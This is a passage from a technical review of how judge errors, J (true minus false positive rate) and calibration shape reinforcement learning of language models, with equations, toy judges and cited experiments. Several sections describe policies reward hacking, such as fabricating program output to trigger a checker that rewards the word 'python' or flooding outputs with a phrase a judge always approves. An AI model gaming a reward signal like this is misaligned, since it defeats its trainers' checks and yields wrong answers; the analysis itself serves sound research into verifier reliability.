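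Good calibration doesn't prevent this. Judge F is perfectly calibrated and gives 0.9 or 0.7 to answers to easy questions and 0.3 or 0.1 to answers to hard ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it approves every answer to the easy questions and none to the hard ones. J is 0.6 over the whole dataset but 0 within each question. Using each group's median as the cut-off would give a J of 0.31 on both kinds of question, but it would also approve about half of every group, including groups in which every answer is wrong.

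A cut-off can also become outdated as the policy improves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared wrong MATH-500 answers from a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. At a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the cut-off for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared, and the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19.

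### How J enters the training equation

Rad and colleagues worked out what a given J does to training. They assume that the judge approves each correct answer with one fixed probability and each wrong answer with another, independently every time. If w is the share of wrong answers, the judge approves a share q = TPR · (1 − w) + FPR · w of all answers, and the rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). After dividing by σ, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

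J/σ.

For Judge B with a cut-off of 0.5, this is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25, the same as with its raw confidences.

As before, the expected change in the policy's logit is proportional to this gap times w(1 − w). Converting it into a change in probability multiplies it by w(1 − w) again, so the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)².

Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers falls or rises. If J is positive, the share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts at random, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, errors in the reward slow training but don't change where it ends.

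They estimate that halving J doubles the number of steps. This is exact without the division by σ, but dividing by σ makes the slowdown depend on the policy's accuracy. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on 25% of answers, so that J is 0.5. At 50% accuracy, the policy improves half as fast as it would with a perfect judge. At 95% accuracy, it improves only a quarter as fast, because a perfect judge would give nearly every answer the same reward, making σ small, while this judge's errors keep σ large.

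"Rate, not fate" also assumes that nothing ties the policy to its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the initial model, errors lower the final accuracy too. If the initial accuracy is a₀, the final accuracy a satisfies

a/(1 − a) = a₀/(1 − a₀) · exp(J/(βσ)).

With β = 2, a perfect judge raises the policy from 60% to 87%, while Judge B raises it to 74%. Training for longer doesn't close the gap. Rad and colleagues find the same kind of intermediate equilibrium when they add a penalty to their equation.

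### The code-generation experiment

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using GRPO with groups of eight, division by the standard deviation and no penalty. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. The last column below is calculated from the equation for a question with 12.8% accuracy and groups of eight.

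| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy after training | Change (points) | Predicted initial speed (error-free = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.08 |

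The sign of J predicts the direction correctly, and when J is positive, the predicted speeds are roughly proportional to the gains. The experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge, because the accuracies still differed when training stopped.

The collapse at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. If the benchmark were a single question, the fall from 12.8% to 0.16% should have taken nearly 2,000 times as long as the error-free rise to 20.8%. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer answers, which run past the length limit and get a reward of zero even when they would have been correct. That would lower J further, but the collapse may also have another cause.

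The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their theoretical result that errors die out faster in the long run when there are no false negatives. But that result favors the setting with only false positives, which did worse.

The standard deviation, σ, is a better explanation. At 12.8% accuracy, most answers are wrong, so a judge with many false positives mostly approves wrong answers, and σ is 0.44. With only false negatives, every approved answer is correct and σ is 0.19. In very large groups, J/σ would be 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight because, with only false negatives, 73% of groups would contain no approved answer and produce no update. Above 50% accuracy, the order reverses and false negatives do more harm, so this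 experiment doesn't show that false positives are worse in general.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also compared the two kinds of error, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks and three runs, was 48.4% after training without errors, 47.8% with a false negative rate of 10%, and 46.8% with a false positive rate of 10%. If accuracy on the training questions was also near 50%, the equation would predict almost equal losses, so this is slightly better evidence that false positives do more harm. The difference between the two is only one percentage point, though.

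### How much random error training tolerates

Small amounts of random error in the grades are hard to detect in the trained model's test scores. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached 44.4% on GSM8K when it trained on exact grades. With 10% of the grades flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, covered a wider range. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, a single random draw either reversed all the test results in a group or left them unchanged. In a second experiment, each group had separate draws for false positives and false negatives.

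| Both error rates | J | Peak, single draw | Late average, single draw | Peak, separate draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.806 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 0.355 | 0.781 |

Training lost little until J fell below 0.4. But reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error, since it flips the sign of every advantage while keeping right and wrong answers separate, and the average update is still in the right direction. A judge usually errs on only some of the answers in a group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers, an error rate of 10% lowered the peak to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups.

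Although J is 0 in the bottom right cell, the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.781, most of the way to the 0.900 of error-free training. This may not contradict Rad and colleagues' theory, because 0.781 is the peak score from about 26 evaluations in a run. A policy that drifts at random will sometimes score well, and a peak score doesn't reflect any later decline. In the experiment with a single draw, the peak at J = 0 was 0.599, but the average of two late evaluations was 0.355, below the untrained model, and the four runs varied greatly.

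The reward in that cell also contained some information, because an answer without a code block got −0.25 and Plesner and colleagues never corrupted this penalty. The untrained model often ran out of space before it had written any code, so learning to finish could raise the score a lot. With separate draws at 50%, every answer with a code block gets the same test reward in half of the groups, so only the format penalty separates the answers in those groups. This may be why the cell scored higher than the run with a single draw. The cell's score is also an average of just two runs with the same random seed. The result shows that a policy can improve when the reward contains information about format but none about correctness, which isn't evidence that it can learn to solve problems at J = 0.

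The full grid of 25 combinations can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives, because swapping the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged. With rates of 5% and 50%, the run with more false negatives scored higher (0.896 against 0.878), but with rates of 15% and 50%, it scored lower (0.860 against 0.886).

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two results that fit the theory less well. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4. In the other, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about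 the cause, and one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Whatever the cause, a large gain on one model doesn't show that the reward was informative.

### When the judge makes the same mistake every time

All these experiments flip verdicts at random, but a judge's errors are rarely random. If its confidence comes from token probabilities, it scores a repeated answer to the same question identically, so a wrong answer that passes the cut-off once will pass whenever the policy repeats it. Different judges also make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in a MATH-500 dataset passed at least six of eight language-model judges. The judges accepted 51% of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15% would have passed that many.

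A judge's repeated mistakes can change the policy that training ends with. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge approves each of them with probability 75%. Another 38% are wrong and always rejected, and the remaining 2% are wrong but contain a phrase that the judge always approves. Each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

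| Round | Accuracy | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 89% | 74% | 0.01 |
| 14 | 48% | 100% | −0.25 |
| 20 | 17% | 100% | −0.25 |

At first, training mostly replaces the rejected answers with correct ones. But answers with the phrase receive a higher reward than correct answers, so they eventually take over. Rad and colleagues' theory still correctly predicts that accuracy rises while J is positive and falls once it is negative. The theory allows error rates to change over time, but their experiments keep them fixed. A J of 0.70 measured before training would not have predicted the outcome.

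*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tests how reward errors affect training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B as policies. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and the answer's content. Random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result. The same was true of systematic false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers in a certain format, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

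Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right number, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

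The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the false positive rate started very low. One error pattern caused a collapse, while a version with strictly more errors only caused a plateau. The damage depended on how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it. The triggers were deliberately simple, but Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure with a language model as the judge, in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

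A policy can often avoid a systematic false negative by writing a correct answer differently, whereas a systematic false positive keeps rewarding it for the wrong answer. This is a stronger reason to worry about false positives than the small differences in the experiments with random errors.

Cai and colleagues report a failure that is harder to explain, in which training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. They set the false positive rate to 20% and the false negative rate to 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format, so J was at least 0.35 for every format. Format alone shouldn't have caused the drop, since a correct answer in any format was more likely to be approved than a wrong one. Identical solutions always got the same verdict, so the policy may have learned to repeat wrong solutions that happened to pass, but the experiment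 doesn't test that.

When Cai and colleagues used a small language model's verdicts as the reward, the results varied with the policy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 20.3% to 27.0%, compared with 31.6% when a rule-based checker provided the reward. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% to 8.7%, but rose to 15.9% with the rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model judge in the same work had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. These rates give a J of 0.50, which should have been enough for both policies to improve.

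Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B on the verdicts of two language models, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the judge's approval rate kept rising. Each judge had only one run, but the smaller judge's result would be expected if the policy had found wrong programs that the judge reliably accepts.

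## What calibration still adds, and how training changes it

Judges B and C rank the answers identically, so the difference in their scales has mainly affected the speed of training. If the objective also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the scale can also affect the final policy.

The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes the average reward minus this penalty:

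π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀ is the starting policy, r(y) is the reward of answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A bonus shared by all answers to a question cancels in Z, so only differences in reward between answers count, as in GRPO, but the size of those differences now matters.

On the earlier question with 60% accuracy, Judge B gives 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.3 to the other half. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of the better half by exp(0.6/0.1) = 403 relative to the worse half. The better half is 90% correct and the worse half 30% correct, so accuracy becomes (0.9 · 403 + 0.3)/404, or about 90%. Judge C's scores of 0.99 and 0.80 for the same halves give a factor of only exp(1.9) = 6.7 and an accuracy of 82%.

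| β | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90% |

Reducing β helps Judge C catch up, but neither judge can take the policy past 90%, because neither can distinguish correct from wrong answers within the better half. Discrimination limits how high the policy can get, and the scale and β together determine how close it gets to that limit.

Two common choices make the scale matter less in practice. First, if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, Judges B and C give the same advantages at every step and train the policy to the same end point. Second, many runs use a very weak penalty. Agnihotri and Kapoor set β to 0.001, which would put even Judge C's optimum at the ceiling, and stopped after 100 steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy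 has moved a certain distance.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even when the reward is perfect and many other answers are nearly as good.

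Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that calibration makes this a principled Bayesian update, which is true if the reward is the logarithm of the confidence but not if it is the confidence itself. Conditioning on the answer being correct multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of being correct, so an answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.9 should gain a factor of three over one with 0.3. Using the raw confidence as the reward with β = 0.1 gives a factor of 403. If the reward is log c, where c is the confidence, and β = 1, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(log c) = c, as Bayes' rule requires. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) similarly proves that if the reward is the log-probability of positive feedback, the optimum is the starting model conditioned on positive feedback. For rewards in general, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized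 RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls exp(r/β) only a pseudo-likelihood.

With the log reward, accuracy rises from 60% to 75% under Judge B and to 63% under Judge C. Keeping each answer with probability equal to its confidence c, then imitating the kept answers, gives the same figures, since both methods weight each answer by c. The two judges rank answers identically, so the 12-point difference is entirely due to calibration. Judge B's 75% is still well below the 90% ceiling because a correct Bayesian update keeps some probability on doubtful answers. Someone who only wants accuracy would choose a smaller β.

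### Adding other rewards and comparing questions

Calibration also matters when confidence is one of several rewards. Suppose an answer earns an extra 0.25 for following a required format. Under Judge B, a well-formatted answer from the worse half gets 0.55, less than the 0.9 for an unformatted answer from the better half. Under Judge C, the same two answers get 1.05 and 0.99, so the format bonus outweighs correctness.

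Agnihotri and Kapoor combine two outputs of their judge in this way for hard problems:

reward = c + (1 − c) · 0.5 · progress,

where progress is the expected share of the solution's steps that come before the first error. An answer that the judge considers certainly correct gets 1, and one that it considers certainly wrong gets up to 0.5 for a good start. In training on problems that the policy mostly failed, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. The average confidence was only 0.28, so at least 0.13 of the wrong answers' reward came from partial credit. The balance between being right and getting part of the way there depends on the confidence scale, which a ranking metric doesn't measure.

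Even if confidence is the only reward, its scale affects how much weight each question gets, unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. A judge that is calibrated within each question gives nearly equal scores when it can't tell the answers apart, so its guesses barely change the policy. An overconfident judge might give 0.95 and 0.05 at random. In a batch with one such question and one that Judge B scores, the randomly scored question would account for 69% of the total squared advantage.

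Comparisons across questions can reverse the ranking of judges. Suppose someone keeps every answer with a confidence above 0.5 as an example to imitate. Judge D, which was useless for GRPO, selects only answers to easy questions, and 95% of them are correct. Judge E, which ranked the answers to each question perfectly, selects only answers to hard questions, and 5% of them are correct. (The policy would still learn little from Judge D's selection, which contains easy answers that it already gives.)

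Confidence can also help choose training questions. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, 57% of the groups were entirely right or entirely wrong, so they gave the policy almost no training signal about correctness. If confidence is calibrated on a question, its average over the answers estimates the policy's accuracy on that question. Judge A is useless as a reward, but its average gives the right estimate of 60%, whereas Judge C's average of 89.5% makes the question look too easy to be worth much training. R-Zero, a related system described by He et al., rewards one model for writing questions that another answers with about 50% confidence.

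*When Self-Belief Misleads* uses a small classifier to estimate the chance that the policy's most frequent answer to a training question is right. The method keeps the 10% to 25% of math questions with the highest estimates and multiplies their advantages by the estimate. It then gets reference answers for the 20% of questions where it predicts a correction would change the advantages most, and drops the rest. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 32.0% when it trained on its own most frequent answers and 41.1% with reference answers for every question. Using reference answers for a random 20% of questions and the model's most frequent answers for the others gave only 32.2%, so much of the benefit comes from choosing what to correct and what to leave out. The method needs only a ranking to select the most reliable questions,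 but multiplying advantages by the estimate requires the estimates to have a meaningful scale.

### Picking the highest score

A person who picks the highest of several noisy scores will usually be disappointed. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proposes a Bayesian correction for this effect. In its example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

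Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of the effect, assuming normally distributed values and errors:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each option. For three options, κ is 0.85. In Smith and Winkler's example, h² is 0 and σ is 1, so the overstatement is also 0.85. Multiplying each score's distance from the average by h² removes the overstatement.

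Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. With 16 test items, the best rewrite's measured advantage over the other candidates was off by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage cut this error to 0.6 points.

A calibrated confidence needs no shrinkage because it is right on average for a given score, and the score determines the choice. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average for a given true value. If Judge B scores eight answers, the highest confidence is 0.9 in all but one of 256 groups, and 90% of the answers with that score are correct. Judge C makes the same choices but reports 0.99 where Judge B reports 0.9.

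The confidence has to be calibrated within each question, though. Judge G was perfectly calibrated over its dataset, but its confidence of 0.7 mostly indicated an easy question. If we pick its highest-scored answer out of eight on each question, easy and hard, its confidence in the picks averages 0.67, but only 48% of them are correct.

Even a small group of overrated answers can greatly reduce accuracy when selection is strong. Suppose Judge B gives 0.99 instead of 0.9 to one of the five wrong answers in its better half. Its AUROC falls only from 0.813 to 0.803. Under the penalized objective, the optimum has an accuracy of 87% with β = 0.1, 32% with β = 0.02 and under 1% with β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, almost all the probability goes to that one answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that staying close to the starting policy limits how much the probability of such answers can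 change, but this guarantees a low final probability only if the starting probability was also low.

Picking the best of N answers has the same weakness. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall as N grows only if, somewhere in the score range, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. With N = 64, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of scores, which have little influence on AUROC. In a toy model from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as selection becomes stronger, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on one overrated output.

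Such failures seem to be uncommon with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models with 32 answers per question, and found a few failures, all in code generation. In a separate experiment, they had a reward model score mathematics answers without giving it the problems. Accuracy peaked with 4 answers and was 6 points lower with 256. When they included the problems, they found no clear decline.

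### Why calibration doesn't follow the policy

An ideal update would preserve Judge B's calibration. It multiplies the probability of every answer at the same confidence level by the same factor, so the better half stays 90% correct however common it becomes. A real update changes parameters that many answers share. If the wrong answers in the better half all use a shortcut that the network learns quickly, they might grow from 10% to 50% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9. Judge B would then be badly overconfident, although it hasn't changed. The policy may also start writing answers that were too rare to appear in the sample used to measure calibration.

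Changing the set of questions can have the same effect. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's correction on problems of mixed difficulty. On the problems that their policy mostly failed, 17% of the answers were correct, but the average confidence was 0.28. The judge still discriminated fairly well on these problems, with a pooled AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.956 on the full training set. Calibration also varied by subject. Before the correction, answers scored above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in mathematics but 74% of the time in code, where the judge couldn't run the programs.

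### The rise and fall of self-confidence rewards

When a model scores its own answers, training changes how it scores answers as well as the answers it gives. He et al. tracked this in a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewarded for matching its own majority answers on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, the model did at least as well as one trained on reference answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the reference answers both fell.

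Their theory that training only strengthens the answers a policy already favors can explain the early gains. Take 100 questions on which the favored answer is right 60 times. Suppose the policy answers correctly 60% of the time on those 60 questions and 20% of the time on the other 40, for an overall accuracy of 44%. If training makes it always give its favored answer, accuracy rises to 60%. If the favored answer is right on only 30 of the 100 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 32% to 30%.

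This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in the first case should level off at 60% and stay there. He and colleagues' theorem assumes that the favored answer to each question never changes. For accuracy to collapse after rising, right answers must stop being the favored ones on some questions, or the policy must earn reward in some other way.

Both seem to happen. A reward based on the probability of the whole text favored short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly. As for answers losing their lead, He and colleagues found that training runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems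 as with 32. They suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally, while training on a large one changes its general behavior.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* provides more direct evidence that wrong favored answers cause the collapse. The researchers checked every majority answer against the reference and gave the question a weight of zero if they disagreed. With the wrong answers removed, training stayed stable for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With them left in, the accuracy of the majority answers was already declining before performance dropped sharply. This filtering isn't a remedy, because it requires already having the reference answers.

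On logic puzzles, training the 8-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers lowered its accuracy from 12.4% to 9.4%, while training it on reference answers raised accuracy to 92.7%. The 4-billion-parameter model started lower, at 4.5%, but rose to 26.3% after training on its own majority answers. Initial accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether self-training will work.

He et al. propose using the timing of the collapse to test how much a model would gain from ordinary training on reference answers. They trained seven models from three families, each on its own majority answers, and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the reference answers. In their fastest setting, that step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that reached it later also gained more from ordinary training. The sample is small, but the test needs less than a fifth of the computation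 of full training.

Training can improve a policy even when most of the rewards are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved the policy on two competition benchmarks. They attribute the gain to sharpening that carries over to questions where the policy's favored answer is right. The policy may also have learned to format its answers properly, which doesn't require correct rewards.

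Training with reference answers doesn't keep self-confidence informative either. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on right-or-wrong rewards and tracked its confidence on a set of competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and overconfidence increased. The variance is across answers to different questions, so it doesn't directly measure the spread within a group. But nearly all confidences were close to 1, which leaves little room for them to differ within a group.

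### Why AUROC changes as the policy improves

A judge's AUROC can change even if the judge and its calibration don't. Suppose Judge B gives every answer a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3, and training steadily makes the model more likely to produce the 0.9 answers without changing the fraction of right answers at either level. The first column below is the factor by which the ratio of 0.9 answers to 0.3 answers has grown.

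| Factor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 85% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 88% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 403 | 90% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

At first, most wrong answers have a confidence of 0.3, so Judge B easily separates them from correct answers. Training removes those first, leaving mostly wrong answers with a confidence of 0.9, which Judge B can't distinguish from correct ones. By the last row, the policy has learned almost everything it can from Judge B's confidence, so the AUROC is close to 0.5 even though the judge is still perfectly calibrated.

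AUROC can therefore fall during training even when the policy is not exploiting the judge. Accuracy on a few labelled answers would show whether it is, because accuracy rises in the table but would fall if overrated wrong answers were becoming more common. AUROC can also rise when the policy is collapsing, because the policy may start to write obvious nonsense alongside its normal answers, which makes more of its errors easy for the judge to detect.

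### What freezing the judge prevents

With a frozen judge, the policy cannot raise its own reward by becoming more confident. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer with a probability of 60% and the right one with 40%, and each answer's reward is its current probability. Each round of training multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Over five rounds, the wrong answer's lead in reward grows from 0.2 to 0.74, and its probability rises to 93%. If a frozen judge keeps the rewards at their initial values of 0.6 and 0.4, the wrong answer's probability rises to 80%.

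So freezing slows the process, but the policy still moves towards the wrong answer. To reverse the direction, the judge has to give the right answer higher confidence, which requires information that the initial policy didn't use. That information needn't come from a larger model. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a policy checked its own solutions to puzzles that involved combining given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Checking such a solution is much easier than finding one. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the policy seemed to be exploiting its own checks, but then recovered, and the policy kept improving.

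Freezing the judge also lets the policy exploit the judge's repeated mistakes. Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge showed no sign of being exploited over 100 steps, but its calibration and AUROC still depend on which answers the policy writes. A fixed cut-off can become outdated for the same reason. Updating the judge on freshly labelled answers from the current policy would address this, but updating it on the policy's own verdicts would bring back the feedback loop that freezing was meant to break.

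## Which changes to the judge improve its ranking of answers

A judge can be well calibrated and still give right and wrong answers nearly the same confidence. To rank them better, it needs more information about each answer, or training to use the information it has. Rescaling its scores won't help, because it keeps them in the same order.

Several groups have tried to improve models' confidence, mostly so that people can rely on it. When they report AUROC, they pool answers to different questions. A higher AUROC may therefore only mean the model has become better at recognizing hard questions, which would be useless in GRPO, as with Judge D.

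### Why a proper scoring rule rewards discrimination

The most direct approach is to train the judge on its own Brier score. For a calibrated judge, the reliability term in Murphy's formula is zero, which leaves

Brier = uncertainty − resolution.

The uncertainty is fixed, so such a judge can improve its score only by raising the resolution. That is why Judge B scores better than Judge A (0.15 against 0.24). Judge B also has a better logarithmic score (−0.47 against −0.67), which is calculated from log c for a correct answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one.

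But the scoring rule rewards the model just as much for distinguishing hard questions from easy ones as for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. If four answers to a hard question are all wrong and the model states confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, a Brier reward gives them −0.81, −0.25, −0.49 and −0.09. Training then teaches the model that the question is hard and that it should be less confident on it.

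Training can also stall before the model learns to tell good answers from bad ones. A model that always states 0.99 on the question where 60% of answers are correct has a Brier score of 0.39. Always stating 0.6 lowers the score to 0.24 and requires learning only one number. The remaining improvement, to Judge B's 0.15, is smaller and requires telling the answers apart. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it learns by comparing samples. If every sample states 0.6, comparing them can't reveal that a different number would have scored better.

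### Rewarding the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state a confidence in each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. They trained one model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. The first four rows below use a model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards.

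| Source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Math ECE | Math AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe on internal activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Separate 7B classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a short supervised warm-up | | | 0.08 | 0.78 |

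The scores in the first row are close to what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. On HotpotQA, 63% of the model's answers were right, so constant certainty would give an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. RLCR improved both metrics substantially. Yet the token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, despite an ECE twelve times as high. Damani and colleagues consider token probabilities a poor source of confidence because they are so overconfident, but rescaling could correct the overconfidence. On mathematics, though, the token probabilities ranked answers barely better than chance.

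The linear probe has the opposite problem. Its ECE on HotpotQA is a fairly good 0.10, but its Brier score of 0.24 is no better than the 0.233 it would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.63.

The classifier, trained on labelled answers, is the closest of these to a separate judge. It ranked mathematics answers better than plain RLCR did, but RLCR matched it after a warm-up on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up raised RLCR's AUROC by 0.11 but hardly changed its ECE. On subjects outside their training data, the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.55, compared with 0.68 and 0.60 for the two RLCR models without the warm-up.

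All these AUROCs are pooled across questions, and the HotpotQA training data gave the model an easy way to learn about difficulty. A third of the questions lacked both paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked one. Noticing that a paragraph is missing lowers the model's confidence in every answer to the question equally. But the model trained with RLCR also seems to have learned something about individual answers. When it answered each question several times and the researchers selected its most confident answer, accuracy rose with the number of samples, which wouldn't be expected if confidence reflected only the question's difficulty.

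*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score instead. Llama-3-8B answers a question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward applies only to the confidence, so training doesn't target the answers. They trained the model on TriviaQA and compared the result with a probe trained on the model's internal activations. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

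| Test set | Before training | Trained probe | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346, 0.586 | 0.019, 0.817 | 0.023, 0.859 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282, 0.543 | 0.482, 0.537 | 0.293, 0.639 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448, 0.508 | 0.210, 0.551 | 0.115, 0.665 |

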